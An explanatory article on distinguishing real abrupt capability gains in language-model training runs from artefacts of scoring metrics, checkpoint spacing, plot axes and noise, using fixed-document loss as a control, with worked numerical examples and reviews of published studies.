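# Telling real jumps in a model's capabilities from artefacts of measurement: loss controls and checkpoint spacing

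## What counts as a jump in a training curve, and what could cause one

Researchers can track how a large language model gains abilities by testing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. Most abilities improve gradually, but occasionally one seems to arrive all at once, with the model failing nearly every test question at one checkpoint and passing most of them at the next. Such a jump may reflect a sudden change in the model, or it may come from the scoring method, the spacing of the checkpoints, or other features of the measurement. The difference matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because they need to know whether a harmless result today is likely to hold after another month of training.

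### Steps, tokens and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour) so that the model gives a slightly higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

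A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The checkpoint grid is the set of training steps at which researchers saved or evaluated checkpoints. Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of open models with unusually many checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Pythia's grid. It has 154 checkpoints: one before any training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

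The standard measure of progress is the loss, which is the negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, illustrates this with "I like my coffee with cream and ___", where a good model should give "sugar" a high probability. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the model has the words "I like my coffee" and must predict the next four tokens, each time from the true text before it.

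| Next token | Probability, early checkpoint | Loss (nats) | Probability, later checkpoint | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cream | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| and | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| sugar | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Mean** | | **3.11** | | **1.50** |

A model that assigned the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, and language models start training near that value. About three fifths of the improvement in the table comes from "sugar" alone, which the two means don't show.

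The loss that a training program logs at each step is computed on the batch the model has just processed, so it varies with the text in that batch. Fixed-document loss avoids this variation because it is computed on the same set of documents at every checkpoint. An evaluation set is any fixed collection of test material, and a capability metric is a number computed from it at each checkpoint that is meant to measure one ability, such as the share of addition problems the model gets right. That share is a threshold metric, because an answer gets no credit unless it is entirely correct. The log probability of the correct answer is a continuous metric, so it registers small improvements. Every run also has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

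### Emergence across model sizes and within one run

The debate about sudden abilities began with comparisons between finished models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Their scores then rose sharply, at 13 billion parameters (weights) for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps came from the way the models' answers were scored.

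Each of the few points on those curves is a separate model. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite the scores for three-digit addition: 1 per cent for a model with six billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Nearly all of the rise occurs between the last two models, which differ thirteenfold in size, and there is no score for any size in between.

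The subject here is a different observation, emergence within one training run, where the architecture, data and seed stay the same and only the amount of training varies. Baherwani and colleagues looked for it in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One of their tasks was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In the run they plot for this task, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the small models never learned it, while all twenty runs at the two largest sizes did.

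This result suggests a possible connection between the two kinds of emergence. If models gain an ability at a partly random point in training, and bigger models tend to gain it sooner, then a comparison of finished models will show the ability appearing with size. Baherwani and colleagues argue that this is what happens. Their evidence comes from small models and mostly from tests with a single prompt. It is a good reason to study individual training runs closely, but a weaker reason to believe that the jumps in GPT-3 had the same cause.

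### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Writers on machine learning often call a jump a phase transition. In physics the term has an exact meaning, which Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, sets out. A phase transition is a discontinuity, at some critical temperature, in a bulk quantity derived from the free energy (the function from which a system's other thermal properties follow). A system with a finite number N of particles cannot have one, because its free energy F_N is a perfectly smooth function of temperature. The discontinuity can appear only in the free energy per particle as N grows without limit:

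f(β) = lim (N → ∞) F_N(β) / N

Here β is the inverse temperature. In a first-order transition, f has a kink, so its first derivative does not exist at the critical point. In a second-order transition, the first derivative exists but the second does not. A bucket of water contains a finite number of molecules, about 10²⁵, so even freezing is, strictly speaking, a smooth but extremely steep change.

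A few machine-learning papers keep to this standard. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) describes how the curvature of a trained network depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each step. The final curvature is constant below a critical learning rate but not above it. The paper claims a true break only for networks of unlimited width, and allows that the change may be smooth in any real network. The learning rate is a setting of the run, much as temperature is a setting of an experiment. Elapsed training time is not such a setting, and a model in the middle of training has not reached equilibrium.

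Most uses of "phase transition" are much looser. Wei and colleagues apply the phrase to any dramatic change that one would not have expected from smaller systems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, use it for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure, which need not be discontinuous. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) borrows the mathematics of free energy but does not assume that all performance jumps are genuine phase transitions. The meaning of "emergence" has also changed. In complexity science, as Krakauer and colleagues point out, it means that a system admits a new and simpler description, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of single molecules, and it need not be abrupt.

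It is clearer to use "phase transition" only for a claim about cause, namely that the model itself changed in kind over a short stretch of training, and to use another word for the observation alone.

### A descriptive definition, and six explanations

A jump is a change between neighbouring checkpoints that is large compared with the changes before and after it. For example, suppose a model's accuracy on a test, measured every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 6,000, is 2, 3, 3, 41, 44 and 45 per cent. The 38-point rise between steps 3,000 and 4,000 is a jump, since accuracy rises by no more than 3 points in any other interval. The onset interval is the stretch between the last checkpoint without the capability and the first with it. If 41 per cent counts as having the capability and 3 per cent does not, the onset interval is also steps 3,000 to 4,000. The transition width is the amount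 of training over which the capability goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its total rise. Here it is less than 1,000 steps, but the checkpoints are too far apart to determine whether it is 900 steps or 9.

The definition leaves the cause open, and there are at least six candidates.

| Explanation | How it produces a jump | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The score registers nothing until an answer crosses a line | Score the same checkpoints with a continuous metric |
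| General improvement | The whole model was improving fast at that time, this ability included | Compare with fixed-document loss at the same checkpoints |
| Horizontal axis | The scale of the plot squeezes a long stretch of training into a short distance | Redraw against steps or tokens on a linear scale, and against loss |
| Checkpoint spacing | A gradual rise fits between two distant checkpoints | Evaluate more checkpoints inside the onset interval, or claim no more than the interval |
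| Noise or seed | The test is too small, or the jump belongs to one run's random choices | Put error bars on each score and repeat the run with other seeds |
| Real change in the model | A new internal mechanism takes over | Compare the model's internals on either side and intervene on them |

The choice of metric or horizontal axis can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. Many published curves also use a logarithmic horizontal axis, a practice that *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) criticises. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the second half of a run of 128,000 steps takes up about one seventeenth of the width, so a rise spread over half the training can look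 sudden.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make it hard to judge how abrupt a change was, even in careful work. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters through ten published checkpoints each. In one of them, OLMo 1B, the paper's measure of how heavily the model attends to the marker at the start of a text rose from 7 per cent after 117 billion tokens of training to 70 per cent at the next checkpoint, after 264 billion. According to the paper, the underlying change could be sharper or smoother than it appears at this spacing.

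A model that truly gets half of all questions right can score anywhere from 43 to 57 per cent on a 50-question test through noise alone. Results can also depend on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their seeds and found that the results fell into separate clusters, with little in between, even under a continuous metric. A real jump in one run may therefore not recur in a run with a different seed.

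Several of these explanations can apply at once. For example, a threshold metric, widely spaced checkpoints and a logarithmic axis each make a modest rise look sharper, and a single plot can combine all three. The last explanation in the table, a change in mechanism, needs positive evidence of its own, even when the others have been ruled out.

### Three senses of "real"

Disputes over whether a jump is real often run together claims that call for different evidence.

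A report of a jump can make one of three claims. The first is that the behaviour changed abruptly, which researchers can settle with a continuous metric and closely spaced checkpoints, without examining the model's internals. The second is that the behaviour changed faster than the model in general, which requires a comparison with loss on fixed documents. The third and strongest is that the internal mechanism changed abruptly, which scores alone cannot establish.

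Early in training, the loss falls steeply and the model gets better at almost everything, so an ability that improves sharply then may have changed abruptly without outpacing the rest of the model. An ability can also outpace the rest of the model without a jump, by improving steadily through a long period in which the loss barely moves.

A real, abrupt change in behaviour can also come from a mechanism that developed mostly gradually. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Barez and colleagues review work on networks that learn modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face). The components that compute the general solution grew gradually during the long plateau, and test accuracy jumped only once they dominated and the memorising components had gone. It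 is unsettled whether this also happens in large language models, since the grokking experiments use tiny datasets and go over them many times.

### Why safety evaluators care

Evaluators would like to test a model during training and infer what it will be able to do by the end. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for a science of training dynamics, describe predicting the loss as routine but predicting capabilities as unsolved. If a model scores 10, 15 and 20 per cent on a test of a dangerous ability at three evenly spaced checkpoints, its next score will probably be near 25 per cent. Scores of 2, 3 and 3 per cent don't support a similar inference, because a model could get them whether it is about to gain the ability or never will.

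Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that forecasts of further progress can be accurate once models have passed the point where an ability appears, but that there is little to extrapolate from while every available model performs at chance. They add that policymakers need time to prepare for abilities such as deception or writing malicious software. Barez and colleagues argue that if an ability can appear after a little more training, a test that finds no sign of it at an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the final model.

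A jump caused by the metric can still be harmful. Snell and colleagues observe that in many settings that matter for policy, the outcome of interest may itself be all-or-nothing. Malicious code, for example, either runs or doesn't. But a jump caused by the metric may be easier to foresee, because a continuous metric on the same task may have been rising for some time while the pass rate was still zero.

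Changes inside the model may also precede a jump in behaviour. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined the ability to copy repeated sequences in seven sets of public checkpoints from three model families. In every family, a simpler internal component, one that retrieves information from the previous token, appeared before the ability did. The paper fixed its criteria before examining two of the families, which guards against choosing thresholds to fit the result. However, the models had finished training long before, and researchers already knew which component to look for. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. An evaluator tracking an unfamiliar ability during training does not yet know which component to watch.

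## How the choice of metric can create a jump

The scoring method is usually the easiest cause of a jump to check, because researchers can rescore the checkpoints they already have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the best-known case for suspecting the scoring method. They compared finished models of different sizes, but their reasoning also applies to a single training run if training steps replace model size.

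### The argument, premise by premise

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The paper illustrates this with a power law, ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, where ℓ is the loss, N is the number of parameters, c is positive and α is negative. Any smooth decline would do.
2. A loss of ℓ on a token means that the model gave the correct token a probability of p = exp(−ℓ), so p rises smoothly too.
3. The metric gives credit only when the whole answer is right, or only when the right option has the highest probability of those on offer.
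4. The test has too few questions to register low success rates, and there are few models in the range where scores rise.

Under these conditions, a family of models that improves steadily will seem to make no progress and then improve suddenly.

The third premise does most of the work. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. Exact-match scoring requires all of them to be right, so

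accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L = exp(−Lℓ)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability per token, p | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Accuracy, p^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25. The number of wrong tokens, however, always falls in proportion to the error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend scoring such tasks by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. This distance is approximately L(1 − p).

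The paper treats the tokens as independent, though it acknowledges that they are not. The formula doesn't require independence. The probability that a model produces a particular sequence is always the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the earlier tokens. If p is the geometric mean of those probabilities, then p^L is exact for one question when the model samples its answer from its own probabilities. Using a single p for every question makes the formula approximate.

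The formula also limits how sharp a jump exact-match scoring can create by itself. Accuracy reaches 10 per cent when the total loss on the answer is 2.3 nats and 90 per cent when it is 0.105 nats, so the loss has to fall about 22-fold between the two, however long the answer is. If the loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, a model that reached 10 per cent accuracy at step 5,000 would reach 90 per cent at about step 109,000. The early progress would not be visible in the accuracy scores, but the rise from 10 to 90 per cent would extend over about a hundred of Pythia's checkpoints.

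A rise between two neighbouring checkpoints needs a further cause. The loss on the answers may really have fallen fast, the checkpoints may be far apart, or the rise may come from how the model's answers are picked. Many evaluations always take the model's most probable token. The right token then goes from never chosen to always chosen as soon as it becomes the most probable, which may take only a change in probability from 0.49 to 0.51. If this happens on many questions at about the same time, accuracy jumps while the probabilities barely change.

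### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, the standard example of a sudden ability. They used four InstructGPT and GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but the same answers improved steadily when scored by token edit distance. With more test questions, every model performed above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts. However, four models are too few to show in much detail how smooth the curve is, and the two largest differ 26-fold in size.

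The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If sudden abilities came from the models rather than the metrics, they should appear under every reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family. The score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next, so it is high when there is a single large rise among small changes. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, over 92 per cent of the sudden abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. When the researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the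 Brier score, a continuous metric, the jumps disappeared.

The 92 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because a widely used metric will account for more of any finding. The LaMDA result is stronger evidence because the tasks and models stay the same and only the scoring changes. The paper also warns that some jumps will appear by chance among so many combinations of task, metric and model family. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own counts of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000.

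For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images but abruptly when they got credit only for classifying a whole series correctly. Networks that read handwritten digits showed the same effect, especially when the researchers plotted only a few model sizes. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose this way.

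### Too few test questions

A score can also stay at zero because the test is too small. If a model's true accuracy is 1 per cent, the chance that it gets none of 100 questions right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. An evaluator who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success needs about 300 questions if the true accuracy is 1 per cent, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1 per cent.

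A small test can hide rapid progress while accuracy is still low. Suppose a model's true accuracy roughly triples at each checkpoint, from 0.1 to 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the model will most likely score zero at the first two checkpoints, and it has a better than one-in-three chance of scoring zero at the third. The ability will then seem to start at the third or fourth checkpoint, although it grew at the same rate throughout.

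Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, propose a remedy called PassUntil. They let the model attempt each question repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2, instead of adding questions. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They stop after at most about 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect success rates near one in 100,000. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, but it is biased upwards when successes are rare. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 per cent, the average estimate is about 4.7 per cent. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes this bias, as long as the limit on attempts doesn't cut the sampling short.

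Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict the success rate of the largest. Their best result was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted a rate of 5.987 per cent and the model achieved 5.990. A simpler fit to the same data gave a prediction about 9 per cent too high. On guessing films from emoji, a standard example of emergence, the more detailed fit gave a prediction 19 per cent too high, which is still useful for a success rate of about one in 400.

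The method left some irregular growth unexplained. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, improvement accelerated with model size beyond what their scaling law allows. The other three were too hard for the smallest models to yield enough data. The researchers proved that the need for many reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration if success on each step follows the scaling law, because requiring more steps then slows growth relative to that law. They suggest that competing internal mechanisms are the cause, but their only evidence is that a mathematical model of this competition fits the curves, and each task had just 20 questions.

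Using PassUntil throughout a training run also takes a lot of compute. Testing one hundred questions at all 154 Pythia checkpoints could require up to 1.5 billion attempts, so it makes sense to use it only at the checkpoints around the apparent onset. It doesn't suit multiple-choice tests either, because random guessing already succeeds a quarter of the time.

### Continuous metrics can disagree

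Replacing accuracy with "a continuous metric" leaves open which one. For a multiple-choice question, three common options are:

- **Log probability of the right answer.** This is the negative of the loss on that answer, and it ignores the wrong options.
- **Margin.** This is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. It is positive exactly when the model chooses correctly.
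- **Brier score.** The evaluator rescales the probabilities of the options so that they sum to 1, then adds up the squared differences from a perfect answer (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Lower is better.

The table below follows an imaginary model on one question with four options. At the earliest checkpoint, the model gives most of its probability to text that isn't one of the options.

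| Checkpoint | Right option | Wrong options | Log probability | Margin | Brier score | Marked correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 | −3.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | No |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.92 | −0.22 | 0.62 | No |
| Late | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0.48 | Yes |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, the model learns only to reply with one of the options. The log probability of the right answer rises greatly, although the model is no better at distinguishing the right option from the wrong ones. Between the middle and late checkpoints, the model stops favouring one wrong option. The margin and Brier score improve and the answer becomes correct, but the log probability of the right answer doesn't change. A researcher who looked only at log probability would wrongly conclude that, between the early and middle checkpoints,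 the model got better at choosing the right option.

The late checkpoint adapts an example from Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. In that example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 can succeed or fail, depending on how the other 0.6 is divided among the wrong answers. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including intermediate checkpoints from several of the families. They converted log probability into accuracy in steps and measured, for each question, how closely the score at each step tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. After they rescaled the probability to the available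 options, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Converting to the Brier score made little further difference, and converting to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

So most of the predictability is lost when the wrong options enter the calculation, before any threshold applies. Averaging over more questions doesn't restore it, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to the right answer in probability. The probabilities of right and wrong options also tend to rise together with compute, as they do between the first two rows of the table. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to include the probabilities of the wrong options on each question.

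*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that some token positions in a long answer reveal more than others, and an average over the answer can hide the one token on which the model fails. For exact-match tasks, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* takes the highest loss on any single token of the right answer and averages it over the test questions. This measure is continuous, but like exact match it depends on the weakest part of the answer.

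### How far the argument reaches

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. They softened this in the published version, calling metric choice possibly responsible for some emergent abilities and adding that large language models may well have others that are real.

The weakest premise is that loss falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large body of text, and a smooth average doesn't guarantee a smooth loss on the answers to one kind of question. Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, gives a counterexample in a reply titled *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. On a task where models transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss on the answers bends sharply as models grow. He also shows tasks on which metrics that give partial credit jump at the same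 model size as stricter ones.

Later work has found more cases of both kinds. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, rescored 56 models with a variant of the Brier score. A jump on questions in Persian became a smooth rise, but the jumps on arithmetic and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, remained. They then sorted the questions by difficulty. Among small models, scores rose with size on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones, then this pattern reversed at larger sizes, so the average stayed flat. Overall scores rose sharply when both groups began to improve. Some of this pattern may come from the sorting, which relied on the scores of those same small models, but it shows that averaging can produce a jump even under a continuous metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises researchers to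 check results by difficulty and with different prompts, as well as under a continuous score.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides a different kind of counterexample. In one experiment, the researchers reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter model using 80 different seeds, then trained each copy further on a mixture that was 10 per cent MMLU questions. One cluster of copies failed to learn the multiple-choice format, and the split appeared in loss as well as accuracy (p < 0.001). The difference between success and failure was therefore real, but the result doesn't show how quickly any one copy went from failing to succeeding.

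The artefact explanation still has supporters. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, then rose sharply. The paper attributes this to errors that accumulate across steps and predicts that smaller steps would show steady progress, but does not test this. Barez and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2026 and concluded that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples within single runs.

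In one such case, Hong and Hong found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of the text a small transformer produced, such as word length and vocabulary, and inferred that the model had reorganised. The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all describe the same text and one change in it could move them together. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the dispute over metrics misses the point, because emergence concerns how simple components combine to produce abilities that none of them has. That may be true of emergence in the philosophical sense, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular curve jumped.

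A smooth metric can also hide a change that users would notice when the outcome that matters is all-or-nothing. For example, a program of 100 tokens may work only if every token is right. If the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.97 to 0.999, the share of working programs rises from 5 to 90 per cent. The loss per token falls by only 0.03 nats, which would be hard to see on most plots. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that many real tasks need a long series of correct steps, and that nobody may know the steps until a model has solved the task. In that case there is no obvious smooth metric to compute in advance.

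It is best to report both a continuous score and exact-match accuracy, and to test whether the continuous score explains the jump in accuracy. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes such a test for models of different sizes, and it adapts easily to a training run. A researcher fits a curve to the continuous score at the checkpoints before the jump, uses it to predict the step at which exact-match accuracy should rise, and checks the prediction. If accuracy rises at the predicted step, the choice of metric is enough to explain the jump. If the continuous score itself departs from the fitted curve, the jump must have another cause.

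## Comparing the capability with mean loss on the same documents

When a continuous score jumps too, the scoring method cannot be the whole explanation. The next step is to check whether the model improved in general, by comparing the ability with mean loss on a fixed set of documents at the same checkpoints.

### Definition and procedure

Take a set of documents with N tokens to predict in total. For the checkpoint saved at step t, the fixed-document loss is

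L(t) = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_t(token | earlier tokens in the same document)

where p_t is the probability that the checkpoint gives to the actual next token, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L(t). A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20.

The result depends on several choices unrelated to the model's progress. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that measures loss on 546 kinds of English text and code, sets out rules for making such measurements comparable. The rules are meant for comparing different models, but most also apply to checkpoints from one run. The procedure below combines these rules with the other steps needed to study jumps.

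1. Choose the documents before looking at the capability curve, and leave out any that appear in the training data. Otherwise the loss may fall because the model has memorised them.
2. Fix the tokenisation and the context length, which is the amount of earlier text the model can see. Feed in the documents one at a time, and split long ones in the same places every time.
3. Run every checkpoint on these documents, and save the loss on each token as well as the mean.
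4. Score the capability at the same checkpoints, from the same forward passes if possible. A forward pass is one run of a text through the model. It gives a probability for every token, so if the documents contain the test answers, one pass yields both measurements.
5. Divide each change in capability and in loss by the number of training steps in the interval, since checkpoints are often unevenly spaced.
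6. Fit a smooth curve to the loss outside the onset interval. If the loss inside the interval departs from that curve by more than the measurement error, count this as a break.

The last step is necessary because loss normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly, so a large fall early in training may fit the rest of the curve.

### Why the training log is a poor substitute

The logged loss requires no extra computation. In a run that uses each text only once, it is also a fair test on new text, because the program computes the loss on each batch before adjusting the weights to it. The loss varies from batch to batch, but this is a small drawback when batches are very large. For example, the biggest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, processed about 34 million tokens per step.

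Changes in the training data are a more serious problem, and large batches don't help with them. The K2-Horizon run had several planned data changes, and the logged loss moved abruptly at each of the three listed below.

| Boundary in the run | Logged loss before | Logged loss after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training phase 1 to phase 2 | 0.88 | 1.10 | Data mix, optimiser state, learning rate |
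| Pre-training to mid-training | 0.98 | 0.81 | Data, context length (8,000 to 32,000 tokens), learning rate, and weights averaged over several checkpoints |
| Mid-training stage 1 to stage 2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | Context length (32,000 to 128,000 tokens), possibly the data mix |

The loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 because the data changed, not because the model suddenly became much worse. The new mix contained more web text and less source code, which is usually easier to predict. After another 8 trillion tokens of training, the logged loss was 0.98, still higher than before the switch. It fell by only about 0.03 nats over the last 190,000 steps of that phase, so the effect of changing the data was several times larger than the progress a researcher would want to measure. *K2-Horizon* warns against comparing loss levels across these phase boundaries.

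A raw log can also include steps that were not part of the final model's training. When the loss spiked, engineers or an automatic monitor restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint and discarded the steps since then. In the first phase of the largest model's training, 184 of 267 spikes occurred in discarded steps. A researcher who matches checkpoints to a log by step number alone could therefore pair a checkpoint with losses from discarded steps. Fixed-document loss avoids this problem because it is measured on the checkpoint itself.

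### What pairing gains

Using the same documents at every checkpoint also makes small changes in loss much easier to detect. Some tokens, such as an unfamiliar surname, are hard to predict at every stage of training, and others, such as the second half of a common phrase, are easy. Because the documents are the same, subtracting one checkpoint's loss from another's cancels most of this variation.

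As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose that the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation σ of 3 nats at both checkpoints. Suppose also that a token's losses at the two checkpoints have a correlation ρ of 0.95. With N tokens, the variance of the difference between the two means is

- fresh documents each time: 2σ² / N = 18 / N
- the same documents: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / N = 0.9 / N

The variance of the difference in mean loss between checkpoints is 20 times smaller when both are tested on the same documents. For 100,000 tokens, the standard error of the difference is 0.013 nats with fresh documents and 0.003 with the same ones. A fall of 0.01 nats would be indistinguishable from noise with fresh documents but more than three standard errors with the same ones. A researcher would need 2 million tokens of fresh documents at each checkpoint to get the same precision.

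The gain is smaller when the checkpoints are far apart or very early in training, since different tokens may then have high loss at each checkpoint. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is only 5 times smaller. The formulas also treat tokens as independent, which they are not within a document. Resampling whole documents, keeping each document's losses at the two checkpoints together, is a safer way to estimate the error.

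Pairing reduces noise but cannot correct a bad choice of documents. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 391,171 (12.9 nats) on one collection of academic papers and 14 (2.6 nats) on another that overlapped with it in subject. They note that such collections can differ in how their compilers processed the text, as well as in content. A researcher using a collection like the first could get a very precise curve of how the model was learning to handle odd formatting. The comparison is therefore worth repeating on a second set of documents from another source.

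### The four possible outcomes

Once both curves are available, the capability may or may not jump, and the loss may or may not break in the same interval.

| Capability | Fixed-document loss | What this supports | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Keeps to its trend | The score changed faster than the model did in general | A threshold metric, noise in the score, or a general change that the average barely registers |
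| Jumps | Breaks | A general event changed the model, and this ability was part of it | This ability may have changed by more than the general event explains |
| Does not jump | Keeps to its trend | Gradual learning, or none | A threshold metric may still read zero while the ability grows |
| Does not jump | Breaks | A general event had little effect on this ability | The score may be at its minimum or maximum, or the break may concern a quirk of the documents |

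When the loss curve shows a break, a researcher can first check the run's settings. Loss often improves when the learning rate drops towards the end of training, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, and many abilities may improve with it. A jump at that point is a real change in the model, but it has a general cause. To find out whether the tested ability also changed in a way specific to it, a researcher can compare it with other abilities that had been improving at a similar rate.

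### The inference, and its main weakness

When the capability jumps and the loss keeps to its trend, researchers often conclude that the model learned something specific. The argument has four premises:

1. The capability score changed abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints.
2. Fixed-document loss kept to its trend over the same interval.
3. A sudden general change in the model would have moved the loss off its trend.
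4. The score and the loss respond to learning in similar ways, so steady learning would not make one jump while the other moved smoothly.

If all four hold, the ability changed faster than the model did in general.

Error bars on the score are enough to test the first premise. The second premise, that the loss was smooth, can be tested only down to the smallest break the measurement could detect, so a claim of smoothness should include that figure. With the standard error of 0.003 nats from the example above, a researcher could exclude a break of 0.02 nats but not one of 0.002. The third premise is reasonable for changes that affect many tokens, but skills that matter on only a few tokens can change a great deal without noticeably changing the mean loss.

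The fourth premise is often false, because studies commonly compare accuracy, a threshold metric, with loss, a continuous one. If the jump comes from the metric, accuracy will jump while loss declines smoothly. The same pattern would count as evidence of a specific change, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. This is the problem that using a continuous metric was meant to remove.

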